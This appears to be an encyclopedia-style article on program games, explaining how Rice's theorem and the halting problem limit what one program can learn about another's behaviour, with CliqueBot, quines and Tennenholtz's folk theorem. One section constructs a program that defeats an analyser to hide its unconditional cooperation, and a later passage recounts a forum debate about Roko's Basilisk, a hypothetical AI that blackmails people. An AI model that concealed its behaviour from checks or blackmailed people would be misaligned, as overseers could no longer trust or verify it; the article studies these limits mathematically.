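# Rice's theorem and the verification of programs that commit players to strategies

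## Committing to a strategy by submitting a program

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the text of the other programs as input, and its output is the action its player takes. Game theorists study program games because they let a player commit in advance to a conditional strategy, such as cooperating with anyone who cooperates in return. How well such a commitment works depends on how well the player can determine what the other program does. Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits this. It states that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and correctly answer a question about its outputs, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

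### The game and its payoffs

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gave a plain description of it in February 2026 to the podcast host Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*: two strangers each choose between raising their own payoff by 1 and raising the other's by 3, and each cares only about their own. Giving is cooperation and taking is defection. The payoffs, with player 1's first in each pair, are those that Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses as well:

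| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who choose their actions directly therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each by both cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

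In the program game, player 1 submits a program p₁ and player 2 a program p₂. Player 1's action is p₁(p₂), the output of p₁ when its input is the text of p₂, and player 2's action is p₂(p₁). The table then gives the payoffs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player gains by changing only their own. Each program also has access to its own text. Oesterheld treats this assumption as a convenience, because a programmer can write a program that reproduces its own text even if the rules do not supply it.

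Programs may also use random numbers, in which case payoffs are averages. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, treat every program as deterministic and supply the randomness as input. A shared random sequence goes to all the programs, and a private one goes to only one program.

### Why a conditional commitment needs facts about the other program

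Submitting a program can differ from choosing an action because the program can read the other player's program before it acts. But a program that always defects is equivalent to defecting, and one that runs in circles ten times and then cooperates (Oesterheld's example in his conversation with Filan) is equivalent to cooperating.

Suppose two programs form an equilibrium in which both players cooperate and earn 3. If player 2 switched to the program that always defects, player 2 would earn 1 + 3q, where q is the probability that player 1's program cooperates against it. In equilibrium the switch can't increase player 2's earnings, so 1 + 3q ≤ 3 and q is at most 2/3. Player 1's program therefore cooperates with player 2's original program but defects with probability at least 1/3 against the one that always defects, and it must distinguish the two using only their texts.

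Tennenholtz (2004) presented the idea in *Program Equilibrium* as a way of giving exact meaning to the promise "I will cooperate if you will cooperate". The second half of the promise is difficult because it is a claim about what another program will do, and a program's text gives only instructions, from which someone still has to work out the result. If each program runs the other to find out, neither ever finishes, an infinite regress that Howard (1988) had already described in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The earliest solution avoids this by having a program compare the other's text with its own and cooperate only if the two are identical.

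Conditional programs can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because the best reply to defection yields 1. A folk theorem is a result that every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least their minimax payoff arises in some equilibrium, though some versions require strictly more than the minimax payoff. A combination of payoffs is feasible if some combination of the players' strategies produces it. Folk theorems are familiar from repeated games, where players can punish earlier actions in later rounds. Tennenholtz proved one for program games played only once, with any number of players.

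The theorem covers some lopsided bargains. In an example Oesterheld gave Filan, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 percent of the time. With the payoffs above, the first averages 1.8 and the second 3.4. Both exceed 1, so the threat to defect against any other program is enough to deter both players from deviating. The first player's average payoff is three times the other's rate of cooperation, so the bargain holds until that rate drops below one third.

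### Where the idea came from and what it models

Howard credits the economist Ken Binmore with suggesting the study of players whose Gödel numbers, numerical codes for their programs, are written on their foreheads. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Binmore rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational even for such players. In an unpublished 1984 paper, R. Preston McAfee used the language of recursion theory to describe the program that cooperates only with its copy. Howard found it independently, wrote it in BASIC, and learned of McAfee's work just as his own article was going to print.

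Howard wanted to model Anatol Rapoport's older argument that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, so each should cooperate and count on the other to do the same. The argument quickly raises puzzles about free will and backwards causation, which Howard avoided by assuming that each player has the other's algorithm, rather than that the players know each other to be rational. Ariel Rubinstein returned to the setting in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*. According to Oesterheld, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz both proved folk theorems using programs that recognise copies of themselves. Tennenholtz introduced the name "program equilibrium".

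Tennenholtz had software agents in mind, such as the proxies that bid for users in eBay auctions. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programmers each decide whether to open private disk space to public use. Cooper and colleagues add the examples of AI agents, smart contracts (agreements written as code that carries them out automatically) and institutions whose rules are open to inspection. A constitution, or a declared policy of never negotiating with terrorists, resembles published source code because outsiders can read it to learn how the institution will act.

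The model fits some real settings only loosely. Programs already trade shares with each other on a large scale, but the traders are playing something close to a zero-sum game and hide their code, as Oesterheld conceded to Filan. In auctions, only the auctioneer publishes an algorithm. LaVictoire and colleagues grant that full access to source code would be unusual even between artificial agents, but defend it as the limiting case of the partial information that participants normally have about one another. The model applies most directly where each side wants the other to be able to read its code.

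### What a player would like to know

A player who has the other program's text would like answers to at least these questions:

- Does it halt? A program that runs forever produces no action, and any program that waits for its result runs forever too.
- Does it cooperate with my program? This is the condition in "I will cooperate if you will".
- Does it cooperate with everyone? If so, defecting against it pays 4 and cooperating pays only 3. LaVictoire and colleagues regard cooperation with such an opponent as wasted utility.
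- Does its output depend on what I submit? If changing my program alone cannot change its action, I have nothing to gain by cooperating, whatever that action is.
- Does its output depend on its private random numbers? If so, a trial run on other numbers may end in cooperation and the real game in defection.

How hard such questions are turns on the kind of property they concern. Take this program, which receives the opponent's text q and a private random sequence r:

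```
1  let x be the first number in r
2  if x < 1/2, output Cooperate
3  otherwise, output Cooperate
```

A semantic property depends only on the function a program computes, so two programs with the same outputs on all inputs either both have it or both lack it. The program above cooperates with everyone, and its output depends on neither q nor r. The same is true of the one-line program "output Cooperate", which computes the same function. Every question on the list concerns a semantic property, including the question about halting, since the function is undefined at any input on which the program never stops.

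A syntactic property can easily be checked by reading a program's text, without running it. For example, the text above has three lines and does not contain the word "Defect". A program can also base its action on such properties of its opponent's text. Oesterheld mentions one that cooperates if the fifth character of that text is an "a". But syntactic properties are a poor guide to behaviour. If the program above had a fourth line, "output Defect", that no run ever reached, its text would contain the word "Defect" but it would still cooperate with everyone.

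Run properties concern how a program executes. The three-line program reads r but not q. The one-line program has identical outputs but reads neither, so outputs alone are not enough to tell what a program has read. The text may not be enough either. Suppose line 1 is preceded by a long calculation and an instruction to output Cooperate and stop if the result is even. The text still contains the instruction to read r, but whether any run reaches it depends on the result. Because Rice's theorem rules out a general test for whether a program depends on random numbers, the programs of Cooper and colleagues check whether it reads them instead.

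### Decidability and the halting problem

A question about programs is decidable if a single algorithm halts with the correct yes or no for every program. "Does the text contain the word 'Defect'?" is decidable because a search through a finite text always ends. A question is semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms every yes but may run forever when the answer is no. "Does this program halt on this input?" is semi-decidable because we can run the program and answer yes if it stops, but while it is still running we can't tell whether it ever will. "Does this program cooperate with mine?" is semi-decidable in the same way.

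Both definitions concern a single method that works for all programs, so an undecidable question may still be easy to answer for many particular programs. For example, the program "output Defect" clearly halts and defects.

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that the halting problem, the question of whether a given program halts on a given input, is undecidable. The proof adapts easily to a game between programs. Suppose an algorithm H always stops and correctly determines whether any given program halts on any given input. A player could then write a program K that reads its opponent's text, q, and uses H to determine whether q halts when played against a copy of itself. If q does halt, K goes into an endless loop. If not, K outputs Cooperate and stops.

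Now let K play against a copy of itself, so that q is the text of K. If K halts against itself, then H outputs "halts", and K runs forever. If K runs forever against itself, then H outputs "runs forever", and K halts. H is wrong in both cases, so no such algorithm exists.

### What happens when a program never stops

The rules of the game still have to cover a program that runs forever, and one of several approaches is to assign it a default action. Oesterheld allows non-halting to count as defection, and *Algorithmic Rationality* (2011), an article on games whose players choose Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer), reserves a special action for a machine that does not halt. A default action defines a payoff for every pair of programs, but an organiser could not always tell when to apply it, because a program that is still running might yet stop.

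Tennenholtz instead excludes programs that don't halt. His programming language has no loops, so every program in it halts. For richer languages, he requires each program to reach an action whatever the other players submit. A player who submits a faulty program receives a payoff worse than any outcome of the game, and the other players receive one better than any outcome, so nobody has a reason to submit one. The loop-free language makes the rule easy to enforce, but it allows only very simple programs. In a richer language, the organiser faces the halting problem again when deciding whether to apply the penalty.

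Howard would require every program to answer within a fixed time or number of steps, which is easier to enforce than the looser rule he also considered, that a program must stop eventually. Cooper and colleagues define the payoffs only if the programs halt against each other with probability 1. When they ask whether a player could do better by switching programs, they consider only replacements that also halt against the others.

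These conventions change what a player can find out. If every admissible program halts, the first question on the list is already answered, and anyone outside the game can answer the second by running the other program on the text of the player's own program until it halts. Whether the program cooperates with everyone is still harder to determine, because there are infinitely many possible opponents and each run tests only one.

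## What Rice's theorem rules out and what it leaves possible

### The theorem and its proof

Rice's theorem is about partial computable functions. A partial function may have no value at some inputs, and it is computable if some program outputs its value wherever there is one and runs forever everywhere else. Each program computes exactly one such function, so a semantic property amounts to the set of functions that have it. *C6. Rice's Theorem* (Röger, 2024) states that for any set of partial computable functions except the empty set and the set of all of them, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function that program computes belongs to the set. The two exceptions are trivial because an algorithm can always output "no" for the empty set and "yes" for the set of all the functions.

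The proof turns any algorithm that breaks the theorem into a solution of the halting problem. Turing's result also covers programs that take no input, since we can write a program's input into its text. Let M be any program of this kind. Suppose that an algorithm A decides some property that some functions have and others lack, and consider the function that is undefined everywhere. Assume that this function lacks the property. (If it has the property, exchange "yes" and "no" throughout.) Some function does have the property, so choose a program Q that computes one, and write a new program T:

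```
1  run M
2  run Q on the input and output the result
```

If M halts, T reaches line 2 and computes the same function as Q, so it has the property. If M runs forever, T never gets past line 1, whatever its input. It then computes the function that is undefined everywhere, and it lacks the property. A's answer about T is therefore also the correct answer to whether M halts. We can write T by joining two texts, without running it. A would solve the halting problem, so A can't exist.

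The proof relies on the property being semantic both when M halts and when it runs forever. When M halts, T and Q have different texts, but A must give them the same answer because they compute the same function. When M runs forever, A must answer "no" about T, whatever its text is, because T computes the function undefined everywhere. An algorithm for a syntactic property, such as whether the text has three lines, could give different answers about programs that compute the same function.

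In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) worked with the set of all values a program outputs over all its inputs, instead of the function it computes. He proved that no algorithm can decide from the program whether this set has a given property, if some such sets have the property and others lack it. He interpreted this informally to mean that no general method extracts any information about the set from the program, but immediately added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

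"No algorithm" strictly means no Turing machine. To conclude that no player could follow such a method, we also need Church's thesis, the claim that Turing machines can carry out every step-by-step procedure. *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* (Anderlini, 1990) connects that thesis with game theory.

### Does the output depend on the opponent?

Some programs have outputs that depend on the opponent's program and others don't, so Rice's theorem applies to the question of dependence. The general proof gives a concrete case when Q is a program that responds to its opponent in some simple way. Here q is the opponent's text:

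```
1  run M
2  if q has even length, output Cooperate
3  otherwise, output Defect
```

If M halts, adding one character to the opponent's text changes the action. If M runs forever, the program never produces an action, whatever the opponent's text is. An algorithm that decided whether a program's action depends on the opponent's text would again decide whether M halts.

The other questions a player would like to ask about an arbitrary program, such as whether it cooperates with everyone or whether its output depends on its private random numbers, are undecidable for the same reason. The difficulty also arises outside games. A compiler would produce faster code if it could always tell whether an expression is constant, but Röger lists that question among those that can be proved undecidable with Rice's theorem and a small additional argument.

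### Programs that always halt

This argument has a gap when the rules admit only programs that halt. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), for example, assumes a "mutually halting" set of programs, in which every program reaches an action when given any program in the set as input. Tennenholtz's rules and those of Cooper and colleagues have a similar effect. An analyser for such a game only has to be right about admissible programs. The program above is admissible only if M halts, and in that case its output does depend on the opponent. An analyser could therefore answer "depends" for every program of this form and be right about all the admissible ones, but its answers would not show whether M halts.

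A different program closes the gap. What follows is a derivation made here for program games, not a published theorem about them, though its main device is an old one. List all programs from shortest to longest, and alphabetically within each length. Move "output Cooperate" to the front and number the list from 0. Then, for any M, write this program:

```
1  let n be the opponent's number in the list
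2  run M for n steps
3  if M has halted, output Defect
4  otherwise, output Cooperate
```

This program always halts, because it runs M for only a limited number of steps. If M never halts, the program cooperates with everyone. If M halts after t steps, the program cooperates with the first t opponents in the list (numbers 0 to t − 1) and defects against the rest.

The output therefore depends on the opponent if and only if M halts, even if only admissible opponents count. Opponent 0 is admissible, and the program always cooperates with it because M needs at least one step to halt. There are also admissible opponents arbitrarily far down the list, such as "output Cooperate" followed by a long comment. So an algorithm that correctly decided dependence for all halting programs would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same program shows that no algorithm can decide which halting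 programs cooperate with everyone.

Requiring programs to be fast as well doesn't necessarily help. In line 2, the program could run M for one step for each character by which the opponent's text exceeds the shortest admissible program. It would then answer quickly, but its output would still depend on the opponent if and only if M halts. A single time limit for all opponents can help, because a program under such a limit can read only a limited number of characters.

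Hoyrup and Rojas (2014), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, use nearly the same device for another purpose. They build an infinite sequence that is all zeros if a certain program never halts, and changes from zeros to ones at step t if that program halts at time t. If zero stands for cooperation and one for defection, the sequence lists the actions that the program above takes against opponents 0, 1, 2 and so on.

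Rice had already answered the objection about halting in his 1953 article. He showed how to turn any program that outputs at least one value into one that always halts and has the same set of outputs. The new program reads its input as a pair made up of an input for the old program and a number of steps. It runs the old program for that many steps and outputs the result, or a value the old program is known to produce if there is no result yet. Rice concluded that "the same unfortunate situation" holds for functions defined everywhere. He extended the result to the primitive recursive functions, which programs can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start.

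Rice's version is very close to the question of whether a program's output depends on its opponent. Over all opponents, a halting program either always cooperates, always defects, or does each at least once, and its output depends on the opponent exactly in the last case. The only difference is that Rice's programs may output any number, while a program in the Prisoner's Dilemma has two actions. Converting each of his programs into one that cooperates wherever the original gives the same number as on its first input, and defects everywhere else, removes this difference.

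### Dependence is easier to confirm than independence

No algorithm can decide in general whether a program's output depends on the opponent. Among programs that halt against every opponent in the list, however, dependence is semi-decidable, meaning that a search can confirm it whenever it is present. The search runs the program against opponents 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops when an output differs from the one against opponent 0. In the example with a million steps, it stops after 1,000,001 runs.

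No method can confirm independence for every halting program that has it. Testing can't, because however many opponents a program has treated alike, it may treat the next one differently. Reading the program's text doesn't work in general either. Suppose some procedure did confirm independence for every such program. We could run it alongside a search for two opponents that the program treats differently. One of the two would always finish, so together they would decide whether a halting program's behavior depends on its opponent, which is impossible.

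For programs that always halt, the evidence needed to settle the main questions is as follows:

| Question | Evidence for yes | Evidence for no |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cooperate with my program? | One run | One run |
| Does it cooperate with everyone? | No general method | One defection |
| Does its output depend on the opponent? | Two opponents treated differently | No general method |

The asymmetry is a problem for a player who wants to exploit an unconditional cooperator. Before defecting, that player would like to confirm that the other program will cooperate with every opponent, but no general method can confirm this. Two runs against different opponents can, however, show that the program responds to its opponent, if its actions in those runs differ.

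The Rice–Shapiro theorem applies to programs that may run forever. It states that if a property of partial computable functions is semi-decidable, then for any program with the property, some finite list of the program's inputs and outputs guarantees it. Every other program that agrees with the list has the property too. "Defects against someone" meets this condition, since a single defection guarantees it. "Halts against everyone" and "cooperates with everyone" do not, because any finite list of outputs also fits a program that runs forever on every input outside the list.

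Rice conjectured a version of this in 1953. He described classes of sets in which finite evidence can certify membership: a program's set belongs to the class once the program has output every member of one of certain finite "key sets". He suspected that every class whose members an algorithm can confirm has this form. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) credits the finished theorem to Norman Shapiro in 1956. Hoyrup states it by comparing two investigators, one with the program's text and one with only a black box that returns the function's value at any chosen input. For partial functions, both can confirm exactly the same properties.

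Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield, and also Ceitin, proved a similar result about decidable properties of programs that always halt. As Hoyrup and Rojas explain it, an algorithm that decides such a property gains nothing from a program's text beyond the ability to run it. In a program game, this means that if a player could answer some question about the behaviour of every halting program by reading its text, the player could also answer it with finitely many trial runs. Reading might still be much faster, because the theorem only concerns what can be decided at all. The theorem also assumes that players can submit any halting program. Hoyrup shows that in some restricted languages, reading the text can answer questions that trial runs can't.

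In 1958, Richard Friedberg found a property of always-halting programs that someone with the program's text can confirm but someone who can only run it can't. In a version with two actions, an always-halting program is *special* if it cooperates with everyone, or if the first opponent it defects against is number n and some program numbered below n takes the same actions against opponents 0 to 2n.

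Suppose we have the text of a halting program, and so know its number e. We run it against opponents 0 to e. If it cooperates with all of them, it must be special, because either it never defects or it first defects against some opponent n greater than e, in which case program e itself is the program numbered below n that the definition requires. If it first defects against some opponent n no greater than e, we search the programs numbered below n for one with matching actions, and we will find one if the program is special. With only a black box, we wouldn't know e. After any number of cooperations, the program might still first defect against some opponent n and then act in a way that no program numbered below n matches, because there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of action against opponents n + 1 to 2n and only n programs to produce them. So no number of runs could confirm that an unconditional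 cooperator is special.

The text was useful here only because it limited how complicated the function could be. Hoyrup and Rojas prove that, for properties of this kind, the only usable information a program's text adds to the function's values is an upper limit on the length of the shortest program that computes the function. The program's own length is such a limit. This information doesn't help with the questions in the table.

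### An opponent that contradicts the analyser

Rice's theorem implies that every analyser fails on some program, and in a game the other player can write such a program deliberately. Let A be an analyser that takes any program's text and outputs "depends" or "does not depend" to report whether the program's action depends on its opponent's text. A player can submit a program that runs A on its own text and then makes the verdict false. If A outputs "depends", the program cooperates with everyone. If A outputs "does not depend", the program cooperates with opponents whose text has even length and defects against the rest.

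*Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) contrasts Rice's theorem with Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938. Rice's theorem rules out a general test. The recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own text, and this supplies a specific program that exploits a specification once somebody has revealed it precisely enough.

An analyser could still escape by never finishing its work on this particular program. The program would then run forever while waiting for a verdict, so it would be inadmissible, and A would not have been wrong about any halting program. Limiting the number of steps, as before, removes this escape:

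```
1  let n be the opponent's number in the list
2  run A on this program's own text for n steps
3  if A has output "does not depend", output Defect
4  otherwise, output Cooperate
```

This program halts whatever A does. If A outputs "does not depend" after t steps, the program cooperates with opponents 0 to t − 1 and defects against the rest, so A is wrong. If A outputs "depends", the program cooperates with everyone, so A is wrong. If A never outputs anything, the program also cooperates with everyone, and A has failed to report that the program's move does not depend on the opponent.

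An analyser that is never wrong must therefore return no verdict on this program. Anyone who knows that A is never wrong can work out that the program cooperates with everyone, even though A can't establish this. Similarly, a formal proof system leaves some true statements about programs unproved. A second analyser could handle this program as a special case, but the other player could then write a new program that runs the second analyser instead.

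The payoffs can give a player a reason to submit such a program. Suppose player 1's program runs A on player 2's text, defects if A outputs "does not depend" within a time limit, and otherwise cooperates. Suppose also that A is never wrong and gives this output in time for the one-line program "output Cooperate". If player 2 submits that one-line program, player 1 defects and gets 4, while player 2 gets 0. If player 2 submits the program above, A does not output "does not depend", so both players cooperate and each gets 3. Player 2's program cooperates with everyone in both cases, but player 2 gets a higher payoff by concealing this from A.

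Player 2 could also earn 3 with a program that actually punishes defection. But that program would have to determine what player 1's program will do, which player 2 would like to avoid. Concealment requires knowing only the analyser that player 1's program uses.

### Properties of how a program runs

Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of how a program runs, because two programs that compute the same function can execute differently. Röger gives the example of whether a Turing machine passes through all its states on every input. Another machine could compute the same function without using all its states, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, though the question is still undecidable.

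The device of running M for n steps often proves such results even for halting programs. For example, we can ask whether any run of a program reaches its last line:

```
1  let n be the opponent's number in the list
2  run M for n steps
3  if M has not halted, output Cooperate and stop
4  output Cooperate
```

This program cooperates with everyone whether or not M halts, but some run reaches line 4 if and only if M halts. An algorithm that could always detect unreachable lines would therefore solve the halting problem.

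Other run properties are easy to decide. A player can find out whether a halting program reaches line 4 against one particular opponent by running it against that opponent. The difficulty comes from asking about all possible runs at once, so a player who needs to know about only one run can avoid it.

### Does the theorem stop players learning from source code?

A user of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, raised this question in *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source* after reading about Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI blackmails people who could have helped to create it. Arguments about the Basilisk often assume that one agent can read another's source code and find out whether it has some property, such as using a particular decision theory (a rule for choosing between actions). The user objected that by Rice's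 theorem no agent can do this reliably for arbitrary code, even its own or a clone's. If that is right, an agent can't identify which others are open to blackmail.

The first reply made the same point Rice had made in 1953, that the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving facts about a specific program. Another commenter objected that the user's reasoning would imply that nobody can establish anything about any program. This commenter had co-written *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The response compares the situation with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

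These replies are correct about the logic, but how reassuring they are depends on who writes the programs. CSER remarks that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle, and that AI engineers and researchers almost never have to worry about whether their programs will halt. This is reassuring when the programmer wants the program to be easy to understand, as most engineers do. In a program game, the other player may gain from writing an unpredictable program, as the example with payoffs of 0 and 3 shows. But a player who wants to be trusted has a reason to submit the simplest program that will serve.

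A further reply pointed to Idris and Coq, programming languages whose type systems accept only programs that halt. The commenter described such a type system as an automatic search for a proof. Whether a program's output depends on the opponent is still undecidable in these languages. The program that runs M for n steps needs only a loop of known length, so they can express it, and deciding dependence for all their programs would still solve the halting problem. Dependence may be decidable for smaller classes of programs. Duclaux and colleagues assume a finite set of programs, and anyone with the complete list could run a program against every member.

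Turing's proof does not cripple the solver by forbidding it to resolve paradoxes, although one reply rejected the proof for supposedly doing so. The self-contradicting program written out line by line above is an ordinary finite text that always halts, and its output either depends on the opponent or does not. The analyser it runs cannot correctly report which.

The original question also treats an agent's decision theory as a semantic property. Two agents could reason differently and still choose the same action in every situation, so their outputs wouldn't distinguish them. If "uses decision theory X" describes how a program reaches its choices, it is a run property, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. It may well still be undecidable, like the question about line 4. But a would-be blackmailer mainly needs to know whether the other agent gives in to this particular threat,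 which is a much narrower question than which decision theory it uses.

An analyser may also be useful without being right about every program. The course notes *Rice's theorem* discuss static analysers, tools that look for errors in a program without running it. Practical analysers miss some real errors or report errors that aren't there. A player can choose which of these mistakes to accept by using a one-sided check, which is always right when it gives one particular answer but may otherwise be wrong or silent.

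A player can use two one-sided checks for whether a program's output depends on the opponent, and treat any program that neither check settles as unknown. The output can't depend on the opponent if the program's text contains no instruction that reads the opponent's text. It does depend on the opponent if two trial runs that differ only in the opponent end in different actions. The first check settles "output Cooperate" at once, and the second quickly settles a program that responds to whether the opponent's text has even length. If M never halts, neither check settles the program that runs M for n steps, because that program reads its opponent's text and then always cooperates.

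The risk from leaving a program unsettled depends on how the player treats it. A player who defects against every unsettled program is safe from exploitation by those programs, but loses the chance of mutual cooperation with the harmless ones and may get 1 instead of 3. A player who cooperates with every unsettled program may be exploited and get 0. Rice's theorem implies that some programs will remain unsettled, but not that any particular opponent will be one of them.

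The clone in the LessWrong question is one of the easy cases. An agent can check, character by character, whether another program's text is identical to its own, even when it can't work out what its own code will do.

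## Comparing source texts

### A program that cooperates only with its own copy

A player can make cooperation depend on a single comparison of texts:

```
1  if the opponent's text equals this program's text, output Cooperate
2  otherwise, output Defect
```

LaVictoire and colleagues call this program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself. Suppose player 1 submits CliqueBot. If player 2 submits the same text, both programs cooperate and player 2 gets 3. If player 2 submits any other text, player 1's program defects, and player 2 gets 1 by defecting, 0 by cooperating, or something in between by randomising. Player 2 therefore does best by submitting the same text. The same holds for player 1, so two copies of CliqueBot form a program equilibrium.

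CliqueBot's player also never gets 0, because CliqueBot cooperates only with its own copy, which cooperates back. Against a program that always cooperates, CliqueBot defects and its player gets 4. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so players need not choose CliqueBot. A player who expects the opponent to submit a program that always defects gains nothing by submitting CliqueBot instead.

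### How a program refers to its own text

Line 1 mentions "this program's text", which the rules of the game may or may not supply. A program can't simply contain a quotation of its whole text, because the program would then have to be longer than itself. It can, however, contain a template and rebuild the text from it:

```
1  let t be the text "..."
2  let s be t with a quoted copy of t put into its gap
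3  if the opponent's text equals s, output Cooperate
4  otherwise, output Defect
```

The quotation in line 1 contains all four lines, with a gap where the quotation itself belongs. Line 2 fills the gap with a quoted copy of t, so s is the program's complete text, including line 1. Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text a quine.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Tennenholtz extended the comparison to games with any number of players and any finite sets of actions. The players first agree on a strategy for each of them, possibly a random one, that gives everyone at least their minimax payoff. For each player i, they also work out which strategies the others must use to hold i to that payoff. Then they all submit this program:

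```
1  for each player i other than me, in numerical order:
2     if i's text differs from mine, play my part in holding i
      to the minimax payoff, and stop
3  play my part in the agreement
```

Every player submits the same text, but the program can look up which player it is acting for, so identical texts can produce different actions. In the lopsided bargain described earlier, line 3 would have player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate with probability 0.6.

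If everyone submits the program, all the texts match and everyone gets the agreed payoff. If player i alone submits something else, every other program detects the mismatch and carries out its part of the punishment. Player i then gets at most the minimax payoff, which is no more than the agreed payoff. If two players deviate at once, the remaining programs punish only the one with the lower number. That doesn't affect the proof, because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand changes by one player at a time.

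The construction needs very little from a programming language. Tennenholtz's language has assignments, if-then-else instructions, equality tests, and an instruction to play a given strategy. It has no loops, so he writes out lines 1 and 2 separately for each player. He needs an exact grammar because the programs are the strategies of the larger game, and "no player gains by switching" is well defined only once we know which programs a player could switch to. The payoffs also depend on every program reaching an action. In this language, anyone can confirm this by checking that each branch ends in an instruction to play a strategy.

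The agreement can use only independent random choices. For example, two players can each cooperate with probability 1/2, but under this construction they cannot both act on the same coin toss.

### Why Rice's theorem doesn't apply

Comparing two texts character by character always takes finitely many steps, so equality of texts is decidable. Rice's theorem doesn't cover it because it is a syntactic property. Programs with identical texts also compute the same function, so CliqueBot can rely on its copy to cooperate without analysing any code.

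A mismatch settles nothing, because programs with different texts may still compute the same function. A player might prefer a program that cooperates with everything equivalent to CliqueBot, but no algorithm can recognise all those programs, even among programs that always halt. For any program M that takes no input, consider this one, which uses the numbered list of programs from the proof for halting programs:

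```
1  let n be the opponent's number in the list
2  run M for n steps
3  if M has halted, output Cooperate
4  otherwise, output what CliqueBot would output
```

If M never halts, this program computes the same function as CliqueBot. If M halts after t steps, the program cooperates with every opponent from number t onwards, while CliqueBot defects against all but one opponent. A test for equivalence to CliqueBot would therefore solve the halting problem.

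CliqueBot defects against some programs that are equivalent to it. One such program contains CliqueBot's text as a quotation, cooperates if the opponent's text matches the quotation, and otherwise defects. Like CliqueBot, it cooperates only with CliqueBot. But its text is different, so CliqueBot defects against it and gets 4, while the program gets 0. CliqueBot is therefore not a behaviourist program, meaning one that acts the same way towards any two opponents with the same outputs.

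### Two versions of the same rule

Oesterheld gave Filan an example of how easily the comparison fails. One player writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect". The other writes "if the two programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Both players have had the same idea, but the texts differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1 instead of 3. A single extra space in one of the programs would have had the same effect.

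These two programs follow the same rule but, as Filan pointed out, they do not compute the same function. The first cooperates only with the first text, and the second only with the second text. Even a perfect equivalence test would classify them as different, so undecidability is not the only obstacle. Each program's rule refers to the program's own text, so rewording the program changes which opponent it accepts.

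LaVictoire and colleagues observe that the inventors' own versions of the program, Howard's in BASIC and McAfee's as a formula, would have defected against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

Players who can talk beforehand can avoid this by agreeing on a text. Oesterheld thinks coordinating is much harder when people write their programs independently, perhaps years apart, or when the programs do other work besides playing the Prisoner's Dilemma.

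Another remedy is to give each program a list of acceptable opponents. LaVictoire and colleagues consider this only a partial fix, since the programmers of any two cooperating programs still have to anticipate each other. Programs A and B also cannot each contain the other's whole text, because each would have to be longer than the other. Adding B to A's list changes A's text, so B may no longer recognise A. The programmers would have to build both programs together from templates, as in the quine.

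### Putting texts into a standard form

A program can ignore harmless differences by using a procedure N to put both texts into a standard form before comparing them. N might delete extra spaces, rename variables in order of appearance, and turn "if different, defect, otherwise cooperate" into "if equal, cooperate, otherwise defect". The new rule is to cooperate if N gives the same result for the opponent's text and the program's own. If both versions above use this rule, their texts have the same standard form and the programs cooperate. They also now compute the same function, because each cooperates with exactly the programs whose texts have that form.

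N must not remove anything that affects what a program does. If it deleted everything after the first line, for example, a program could copy the first line, defect later, and still pass the test. The players must also agree on N, because it is part of each program's text and two programs with different versions of N will usually have different standard forms.

A better N recognises more programs, but no N can recognise every equivalent program without making mistakes. Let V be a program that uses N in this way, and let P be this program:

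```
1  if N gives the same form for this program's text and V's text,
   output Cooperate
2  otherwise, output what V would output
```

If P had the same standard form as V, P would cooperate with everyone. V doesn't cooperate with everyone, so N would have matched two programs that behave differently. If N never does this, P and V must have different standard forms. P then always goes to line 2 and computes the same function as V, so N has failed to match two equivalent programs. As with the earlier analysers, adding P to N as a special case doesn't help, because the same construction gives a new P for the modified N.

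The argument rules out only a complete N. Nobody has a good reason to submit P, which cooperates with V and gets 0. Authors who want others to recognise their programs will try to write them in a standard way, and an N that handles spaces, names and the order of instructions may cover most of the differences between them.

### Contracts that refer to one another by number

Economists have a similar problem with contracts. A state may exempt another state's residents from its taxes if the other state has a "reciprocal" agreement, meaning one that exempts residents of states with reciprocal agreements. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) analysed games in which each player's contract makes their action depend on the other players' contracts.

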